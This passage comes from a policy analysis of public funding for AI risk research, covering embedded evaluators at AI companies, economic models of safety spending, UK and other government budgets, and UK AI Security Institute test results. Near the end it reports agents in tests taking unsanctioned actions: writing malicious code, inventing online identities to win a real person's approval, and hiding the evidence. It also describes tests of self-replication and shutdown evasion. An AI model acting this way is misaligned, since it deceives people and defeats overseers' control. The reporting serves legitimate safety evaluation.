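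Governments also need their own experts because some evidence can't be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for redacting most of the key evidence, which was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may well be right, but government scientists with security clearance could read the full evidence without publishing it, which would give ministers a better basis for decisions than trust in METR or Anthropic.

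### The case for leaving it to the companies

McCandlish also points out that most of the research happens inside the leading companies. They have the unreleased models, training records, usage data, computing power and best-paid researchers. A public laboratory could spend a year building a small imitation of something that a developer's staff can examine right away.

Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released the results of tests they had run, without taxpayer money, on each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* summarises the results. Some OpenAI models gave detailed help with requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons, while Anthropic's models sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

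AI may widen the companies' lead, because it is already speeding up Anthropic's research and the companies can use their newest models before anyone else. If AI comes to do most safety research, a public laboratory working with last year's model may get its results too late for them to matter.

Governments are slow to fund research even when they are willing. The UK announced the Alignment Project, AISI's main grant scheme for alignment research, in the summer of 2025 and awarded the first grants on 20 February 2026. That is quick for a grant scheme, but AI advances so fast that half a year is a long delay.

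Governments also change their minds. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as freeing innovators from restrictive standards. The centre's new mission was to arrange voluntary testing with industry, concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess rival countries' AI, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A few months earlier, the UK had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

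The US centre still works on some of the most serious dangers despite being redirected. But it also defends American companies against foreign rules, so it has a conflict of interest too. That conflict is milder than the companies' only if someone protects the centre's scientists from political pressure.

Private research is no safer than publicly funded research from a change of leadership or strategy. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The companies' other advantages come mostly from access to their models, and they can give that access to researchers they don't pay.

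### What outsiders can examine

The law gives outside researchers very little right to access AI models, so a university researcher who wants to study an unreleased model has to ask the company. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models in some circumstances, or to appoint independent experts to do it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

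Companies have agreed to a fair amount of testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model, and had worked with the US and UK institutes and several private laboratories. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

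A company can end such an agreement whenever it wants. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found more attempts to probe models for flaws, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' answers, couldn't tell whether they would have done the same without the commitments.

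The companies promised more outside evaluation in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

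Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had since become more open. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms vary a great deal.

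| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
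| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs formal confirmation or its own evidence before it can use what employees tell it |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about models it uses only internally |

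METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

By its own account, Anthropic has therefore begun to keep its promise with one evaluator. OpenAI has not yet kept the promise Altman made. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

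Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, a legal right to speak to evaluators would protect future employees better than a company's assurance.

Without access to developers' unreleased models, even a well-funded public institute could study only released models and whatever developers chose to show it. Public money can't buy that access, so a government that pays for research also has to negotiate for it or require it by law.

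### Does safety research make AI more capable?

Some safety research also speeds up AI development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) partly to align AI, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A critic could fairly say that public money for alignment would subsidise the race to develop AI.

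A rough calculation suggests that modest spillovers from safety research to capability matter little. If a fifth of all computing power spent on safety worked as if the developer had spent it on capability, then in Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5% to 15% by taking computing power from customers would shorten the 18 months by about a week. But discoveries don't arrive in proportion to computing power, and one successful method could have a far larger effect than this average.

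Governments can fund research that does little to make models more capable, such as incident reporting, studies of misuse and work on defences like vaccines. Companies already have reasons to pay for research that improves their products, so the work that adds most to capabilities usually needs a subsidy least. An exception would be a method that made models both more capable and much safer, and that companies would otherwise keep secret.

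### Would public money replace private money?

If a government spends £100 million and companies respond by cutting their own spending by £30 million, the field gains only £70 million. The gain may be even smaller when skilled researchers are scarce, because a public institute that hires from a company's safety team moves existing work rather than adding to it. The evidence from other kinds of research is mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed it in 2000 and found that public funding displaced private spending in about a third of the studies.

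Public funding is most likely to displace company work where companies would have done it anyway, such as routine checks before a release. A government can avoid much of this displacement by making developers pay for those checks and spending its own money on questions they neglect. It can also train new researchers instead of bidding for existing ones. Some displacement is acceptable, because if a public institute runs a test that the developer would otherwise have run, the amount of testing stays the same and the tester has no stake in the result.

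### Ways to pay, and what they cost in independence

A public institute gives a government its own experts and a place to examine secret information. It depends on ministers for its budget and mission, and where access to models is voluntary, it also depends on the companies. If an institute embarrassed a developer, the developer might give it the next model late. A budget fixed for several years and a legal right of access would help with both problems.

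Grants spread the work across many universities and nonprofits, so a new minister can't redirect all of it at once. But the funder still chooses the subjects. Researchers may also depend on AI developers for models, computing power or their next job, which can make them cautious even if no company has paid for the study.

Prizes leave researchers free to choose their methods, and the government pays only for success. But the government must define success in advance, and competitors will design their work around the published test. They also have to finance the work themselves, which favours companies that already have models and chips.

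An advance commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't yet exist. Several governments and the Gates Foundation used one to pledge $1.5 billion to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. A government could similarly promise to buy software that detects AI agents misbehaving on public networks. The sellers would have an interest in shaping the specification and exaggerating how well the software worked. Advance commitments suit defences much better than evaluations, because no developer will sell the finding that its own model is dangerous.

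A levy would make the industry pay without letting it choose the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, should fund safety research. Chips are fairly easy to count, but a levy with a discount for companies' own safety work would be harder to run, because officials would have to tell safety research from capability research. Reserving the proceeds for one institute would threaten its independence, because its income would fall if its findings slowed the industry down. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half of its budget from fees and negotiates many of them with the companies it regulates. Paying the levy into general government revenue would avoid this dependence, but ministers could then spend it on something else.

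Joint funds bring in company money quickly and can bring in computing power too. The Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Its advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties to companies don't matter much when the fund pays for a mathematical result about alignment, because other researchers can check it, but they would matter a great deal if it paid for a judgment on whether OpenAI's next model was safe to release.

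## How much should governments spend, and how much do they spend?

Economists who have estimated how much governments should spend arrive at sums far larger than any existing budget for AI risk research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considered. In his main case, the figure is 15.8%. By comparison, the United States spends roughly 3.5% of GDP on all research and development.

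Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

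### Jones's formula

In the model, society divides its income between consumption and protection against a single risk of extinction, which either strikes at the end of a period or never does. If *s* is the share of income that goes on protection, the best choice satisfies:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He puts the risk at 1% over the next two decades. The value of life, $10 million, is about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000 per person. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he takes as a reason to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

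The full model adds diminishing returns. Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and that no amount of money could remove more than half. On these assumptions, and counting only the lives of people already alive, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption that changes | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
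|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count for as many lives as the present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

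The best share of GDP to spend can fall when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk, the best share would fall to 12.5%, because society could get most of the benefit for less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying most of the other assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs, zero in 33.1%, and in between in the remaining 1.8%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

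He would spend nothing when this condition holds:

*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1

Here *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so he spends. He would spend nothing if protection worked only a fifth as well, which would reduce the product to 0.6, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

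### The baseline costs more than it is worth

Spending 15.8% would cost nearly four times what it is worth on Jones's own valuation. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, it comes to about $88,000 over the decade. In return, the chance of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Jones reasonably adjusts this for discounting and for people having fewer years left when the danger arrives, which lowers the benefit to about $23,000.

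The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his equation sets ten years of spending against only one year's consumption. Including the full cost removes *T* from the condition for spending nothing. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget is zero. The original 15.8% would be right if the risk were 10% and everything else were unchanged. The rough formula has the same problem. Its 1.8% is a total for the whole period, or 0.18% a year over ten years. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero.

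His starting point still holds after this correction. Removing a 1% risk of extinction completely would be worth more than a year's GDP, and someone who expected to do it over two decades could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, as the paper's abstract says. But how much a government should spend also depends on how much safety the money buys, which nobody has measured. Jones chose *ξ* = 0.5 as a round number and tried a wide range around it, so the 65.1% reflects the ranges he chose and is not the probability that large spending is right.

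### How much of it would go on research?

Even a correct version of the model would not give a budget for AI risk science, because it produces a single total for every kind of protection. Most of the 4% for Covid was lost output, and very little of it paid for laboratories. In the AI model, the total could equally cover vaccines, secure software, inspectors, or the growth that society gives up by introducing AI more slowly.

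Research might remove only a small part of the risk, but do so cheaply. Suppose it could remove at most a hundredth of a 1% risk, and that spending 0.1% of one year's GDP, about $29 billion in the United States, would achieve half of that reduction. With Jones's value of life and form of diminishing returns, and all ten years of costs included, the best budget is about 0.03% of GDP, or $9 billion a year. If research could remove at most a thousandth of the risk, and the same spending still achieved half of that, the best budget would be zero. These numbers are invented, but they show that a sensible research budget could be hundreds of times smaller than Jones's baseline and still far larger than any that governments now fund.

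The amount also depends on which of the disputed forecasts is used. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending roughly $5 billion a year in this example. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade and would justify no spending. But the calculation counts only extinction. Superforecasters who think extinction very unlikely may still worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, and much of the same research would help with those.

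The government in Jones's model also doesn't learn over time. It chooses a spending share at the start, already knowing the risk and how much spending can reduce it. A real government could begin with a modest programme, find out which methods work, and then decide whether to expand. A few hundred million dollars would be a low price for finding out whether the right fraction in the research example is a hundredth or a thousandth, since the answer determines whether to spend $9 billion a year or nothing.

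A small field can also grow only so fast. If spending doubled every year from the $100 million that Fist and colleagues estimated for 2025, it would take six or seven years to reach $9 billion and 11 or 12 to reach 1% of US GDP, after the decade in Jones's model had ended. A government that tried to go faster would mostly bid up existing researchers' salaries or fund weaker projects. This is a good objection to spending 1% of GDP next year but not to starting, because a field that takes years to grow can't expand suddenly when the evidence becomes more alarming.

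### A risk that doesn't end

Growiec and Prettner ask a different question but also conclude that the world spends far too little. They ask how much a planner who cares only about human welfare would pay to eliminate the risk of "AI doom", and find that the planner would pay a great deal even when the risk is low. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Jones leaves out this option because he takes AI's development as given.

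The two models also treat time differently. In Jones's, humanity is safe once the dangerous moment has passed. Growiec and Prettner let the danger continue, because an AI system that starts with good goals might pursue them badly as the world changes. A system is *corrigible* if its goals can adapt to new information without becoming harmful. They write the chance of doom as:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

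Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human ones from the start, and *p*₄ that it isn't corrigible. They stress that their numbers are only illustrative because, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities.

If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of doom is about 19%. If research then halved *p*₃, making AI systems much more likely to start out with good goals, the chance of doom would fall only to about 16%, because many of those systems would still go wrong later. Halving *p*₄ as well would bring it down to about 11%. A funder who believed Jones's version might put everything into making the first very powerful system safe, while one who believed Growiec and Prettner's would have a reason to spend part of the money on keeping later systems correctable.

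Their result depends on how much people value becoming extremely rich. In the version they prefer, welfare rises ever more slowly with consumption and approaches a ceiling, so even explosive growth can't make up for a sizeable chance of extinction. Without the ceiling, the planner may accept that risk for the possible riches, but would still pay a lot to improve the odds. Jones's model also has a ceiling, so this assumption doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

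Willingness to pay for complete safety is an upper limit on a budget, much as the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the price of a study. Growiec and Prettner infer from the size of this limit that there is an "alarming underinvestment" in safety and alignment research. The inference also requires evidence that extra research would reduce the danger by enough to justify its cost. They may well be right, since present spending is so low that the research would not have to be very effective. But neither their model nor Jones's can show how effective it would be.

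### What the UK spends

The UK's AISI has published budgets that run to 2030. According to the R&D plans of the science ministry, DSIT (2025), AISI had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and will have £60 million in each of the following four years. That is a cut of 9% even before inflation. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations. The four years total £240 million, which the government first announced in the June 2025 Spending Review as part of £2 billion for its AI action plan (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*). It listed the same money again when it confirmed its research budgets that October.

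The October 2026 Budget reversed the cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for AISI but doesn't specify the years. The trade body techUK, which had lobbied for more AISI funding, counts the AI security money as new in *Budget Bytes* (2026), but says the government repackaged existing money for quantum technology. If AISI spends the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will be £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025/26. The increase will be smaller if the money has to last longer.

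The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Much of the Budget's AI money goes to defence against such dangers, and much of the rest supports British industry. The amounts in the table below come from HM Treasury, techUK and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

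| Item in the October 2026 Budget | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and research on their risks |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Research on jobs, productivity and living standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Biodefence |
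| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |
| Sovereign AI | £140 million | Investment in British AI companies and purchases from them |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Skills for the chip industry |

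techUK adds up "£415m+" for AI security. That total consists of AISI's £120 million, £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, so AISI gets 29% of it. With the AI Economics Institute included, research mainly about AI's own risks and effects comes to £143 million.

The biosecurity money is harder to classify. The new lab will use AI to study biological threats, which is different from testing whether an AI model helps someone make a pathogen. Someone who counts all research into defences as AI risk science could reasonably include it. Professional Security also reports £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, but this may overlap with the money for the centre and the shield, so adding it to the table could count the same money twice.

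Industrial support can be mistaken for safety spending because the same ministers announce both. The Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025 with up to £500 million, exists mainly to help British companies grow. Its new procurement money can buy AI security products, but most of the unit's work would go ahead even if AI posed no unusual danger.

The UK also funds risk research through grants. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so at most £21.4 million of it is public money. The UK government has another £5 million for AISI's Challenge Fund, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000. In 2024, ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. AISI pays for some of its grants out of its budget, so adding all these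 figures to its £66 million would count some money twice.

UK GDP is roughly £3 trillion, so £100 million a year for AISI would be about 0.003% of GDP, a tenth of the share in the invented research example. Spending 1% of GDP would mean £30 billion a year, about twice the science ministry's average annual research budget. No minister could sensibly spend that much on AI risk research within a few years, regardless of the optimal level in Jones's model.

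### Other governments

Most other governments have announced much smaller amounts for their institutes. These figures are what each government first committed, not its 2026 budget, and several are now old.

| Institution | Amount | Announced for |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 |
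| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Start-up funding, 2024 |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, later its AI safety institute | S$50 million | From 2022 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Start-up funding, 2025 |

The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator that writes guidance and enforces the AI Act. Research is a small part of its work, so the EU's larger figure is not directly comparable with Canada's C$10 million a year. Singapore's centre worked on privacy and other "trust" technologies before it took on AI safety. Japan houses its institute within an existing technology agency, and China's is a network of existing organisations, so it is hard to identify what either government spends on AI risk.

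The American figure probably understates public research the most. DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the National Science Foundation and the national laboratories all fund work on the security and reliability of AI from other budgets. If the American figure included all of it, the UK's apparent lead would shrink and might disappear. Differences in institute budgets mostly reflect which governments chose to put this work in a dedicated institute.

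An international total would be misleading because institutes count different things. It would be more useful for governments to publish their spending under the same few headings, such as testing models, alignment, misuse, and economic effects. They could then see which questions nobody was funding.

### Public budgets and company spending

In January 2026 Meta told investors to expect $115–135 billion of capital spending that year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts an extra £120 million for AISI, the UK's main AI risk body, to $161 million. At the same rate, AISI's 2025/26 budget was about $89 million, so Meta planned to invest roughly 1,300 to 1,500 times that amount.

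This ratio compares spending on data centres with spending mostly on salaries. Campaigners like such ratios because they are so lopsided, but Meta's chips and buildings also serve its advertising business and existing users. Testing a model generally takes far less computing power than training it, so a well-funded institute needs to spend far less than a developer. If the price of chips doubled, the ratio would become more lopsided even if the danger and the amount of research stayed the same.

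The ratio also omits the companies' own safety work. Gan's figure for safety's share of Anthropic's research computing, 6% in one week of 2026, suggests that a single developer may spend more on safety than AISI's whole budget. Fist and colleagues' estimate of $100 million a year for the whole technical field is hard to reconcile with AISI's $89 million, unless much of AISI's work falls outside their definition or their estimate is too low. Anyone who estimates the fraction of the world's AI money spent on safety has to say what counts as safety, because the definition could change the result severalfold.

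Still, the gap makes it harder for public bodies to hire, because they compete with the companies for many of the same people, and government pay scales are a serious handicap against an employer with Meta's budget. The gap also leaves public bodies dependent on company resources. The government is putting £100 million into the new AI Biosecurity Lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of model credits. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but the lab would struggle to replace them if either company withdrew.

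The ratio also shows that money isn't the main obstacle for the industry as a whole. A 0.1% levy on capital spending of $115 billion would raise $115 million, more than AISI's annual budget. The companies could pay for the extra research with little effect on their finances, though this doesn't prove that the research would be worthwhile.

### A fixed share for safety

Some researchers want to set the safety budget as a fraction of AI research spending. In October 2023, a group that included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met at Ditchley Park in England and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Bengio and colleagues repeated the one-third figure for companies and public funders in a 2024 article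 in *Science*. They argued that safety research was lagging, at an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications, and should get funding comparable to that for making AI more capable.

One advantage of a fixed share is that spending grows automatically. A company that doubles its capabilities research has to increase its safety work as well, and a government doesn't have to fight for a new sum at every budget. If the rule binds every developer, none loses ground to its rivals by obeying it. The rule also doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of extinction, which is useful because attempts to agree on it have gone badly.

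The choice of one third is harder to defend, because it expresses a view about priorities and isn't based on a calculation. In Jones's model, the right amount depends on the risk and on what the money can achieve, and neither is a fixed share of a company's research budget. A third could be too little for a developer close to building a system it can't control, and too much for one that makes translation software.

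UK budgets show roughly what the rule would mean for a government. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government. If AISI spends its extra £120 million by March 2030, it will have £360 million over the same four years, or 18% of the two budgets combined. Reaching a third would mean moving nearly £300 million from UKRI's other AI research into work on risk. The true share is uncertain, because UKRI already funds some research on AI's dangers and AISI does more than research.

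This uncertainty would be much worse if a company wanted to meet the target with little extra spending on safety. It could relabel much of its product work, such as training models to follow instructions, as safety research. OpenAI's 2023 promise left less room for this because it committed 20% of a fixed stock of computing power to one problem, aligning superintelligence. A binding share would need auditors who could inspect research budgets and judge each project's purpose.

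A share makes most sense for evaluations, because the amount of testing needed rises with the number and variety of new models. For a mathematical problem in alignment, the useful budget depends on how many people have promising ideas about it, which doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips companies buy. If the best proposals funders reject are nearly as good as the weakest ones they accept, the budget is probably too small. If funders already struggle to find good projects, more money should go first into training researchers.

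## What has publicly funded research on AI risk found so far?

The UK's Government Office for Science says that more data cannot resolve uncertainty about AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments can at least reduce it. The British government has paid for about three years of tests on frontier models, and other public bodies have added their own studies, so both claims can be checked against this record.

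The evidence is strongest for claims about what models do today, because tests can measure that. Tests are less useful for predicting what next year's models will do, and even less useful for predicting how much harm people will suffer once a capability is in use.

Most of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first overview in December 2025. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the overview the most robust public evidence from any government on how fast frontier AI is advancing. That may be true, but outsiders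 have to take part of the overview on trust because AISI does not name the models or describe its most sensitive tests in detail.

### What models can do now

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. Its December overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, said that models still struggled with realistic attacks that had several stages. This was out of date within five months. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that a newer version of the same model completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a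 second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. The model also started with access to the network, which was small and had nobody defending it. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would perform against a company with a security team, and AISI is adding active defences to its tests to find out.

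AISI also tests the skills that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet and keep running. In the early stages, the system has to get money and rent computing power, and in the later stages it has to install a copy of itself and keep that copy online. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 such tests. AISI reported that two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025, although models still struggled with the later stages.

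An average of 60% overstates how close systems are to real self-replication, because a system would have to get through every stage in order without anyone noticing. With four stages and an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed only about 13% of the time. AISI's tests are also simpler than the real tasks. The tests are relevant to a crux from the 2023 forecasting collaboration, whether a system could copy itself and evade shutdown. AISI has measured several of the abilities this would require, but it has not found a system that can do the whole thing.

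Models that can do dangerous things may not do them unprompted. In December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities unprompted. But in the summer of 2026, it ran 122 tests in which agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were given a fictional cybersecurity task and internet access. The agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. AISI found no actual damage. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* adds that the agent tried to hide the evidence, and that AISI had never seen autonomy and deception emerge so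 clearly without prompting.

In one scenario tested by AISI, AI agents broke the rules in about 8% of runs. Anthropic's model took 17 of the rule-breaking actions and OpenAI's took 2, but a single run could include several, so the counts do not show that one model is eight or nine times as likely to misbehave. AISI also removes many of the public version's restrictions before it tests a model. The tests showed that agents sometimes deceive people without being told to, but how often this happens in ordinary use is still unknown.

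A government can rely on a finding that models can do something dangerous, because once one model has completed a simulated attack, later models will probably be able to do it too. It should treat a finding that they can't as provisional, since the testers may simply have got too little out of the model. The AI Security Institute once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to a single model, and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

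### What models will do next

AISI tracks how fast hacking ability is growing by calculating time horizons like METR's, at an 80% success rate, from a set of cyber tasks narrower than the ranges. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

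AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months three months later. If models can handle one-hour tasks today, in two years they would handle tasks of about 8 hours at the first rate and about 34 hours at the second. A government that used the first estimate to decide when to strengthen its defences would be badly late if the second were right.

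The AI Security Institute checked whether the February figure depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time moved the figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software data gave a similar 4.2 months. This is good evidence about the recent past, but such a check can't show whether a trend is about to change. The next two models departed from the trend.

AISI doesn't know whether those two models are exceptions or the start of faster growth, partly because it has too few hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

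Public testing has therefore narrowed this question only a little. It supports AISI's conclusion that AI's hacking ability doubles over months rather than years. But AISI also says its evidence does not show how the pace will change or when AI will reach any particular threshold, so a minister planning for 2028 still has to choose between forecasts.

The spread of existing capabilities is somewhat easier to predict. In late 2025, the AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. It has since put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These estimates give officials a rough idea of how long they have after a private model gains a dangerous ability before anyone can download something similar.

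### What harm follows

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring an AI system's ability can leave much unknown about the harm it might cause. AISI supported the work, and five of the eight authors are affiliated with it. The researchers analysed 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to change their minds, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

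| AI's opponents | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, a week in advance | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 4.6 |

The researchers then let most of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and it still won. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to the length and speed of a debater's. The advantage seems to come from how much the AI says. It normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 under the restriction, and participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A messaging platform might therefore weaken persuasive AI by limiting the length and speed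 of automated replies, without judging whether each claim is true.

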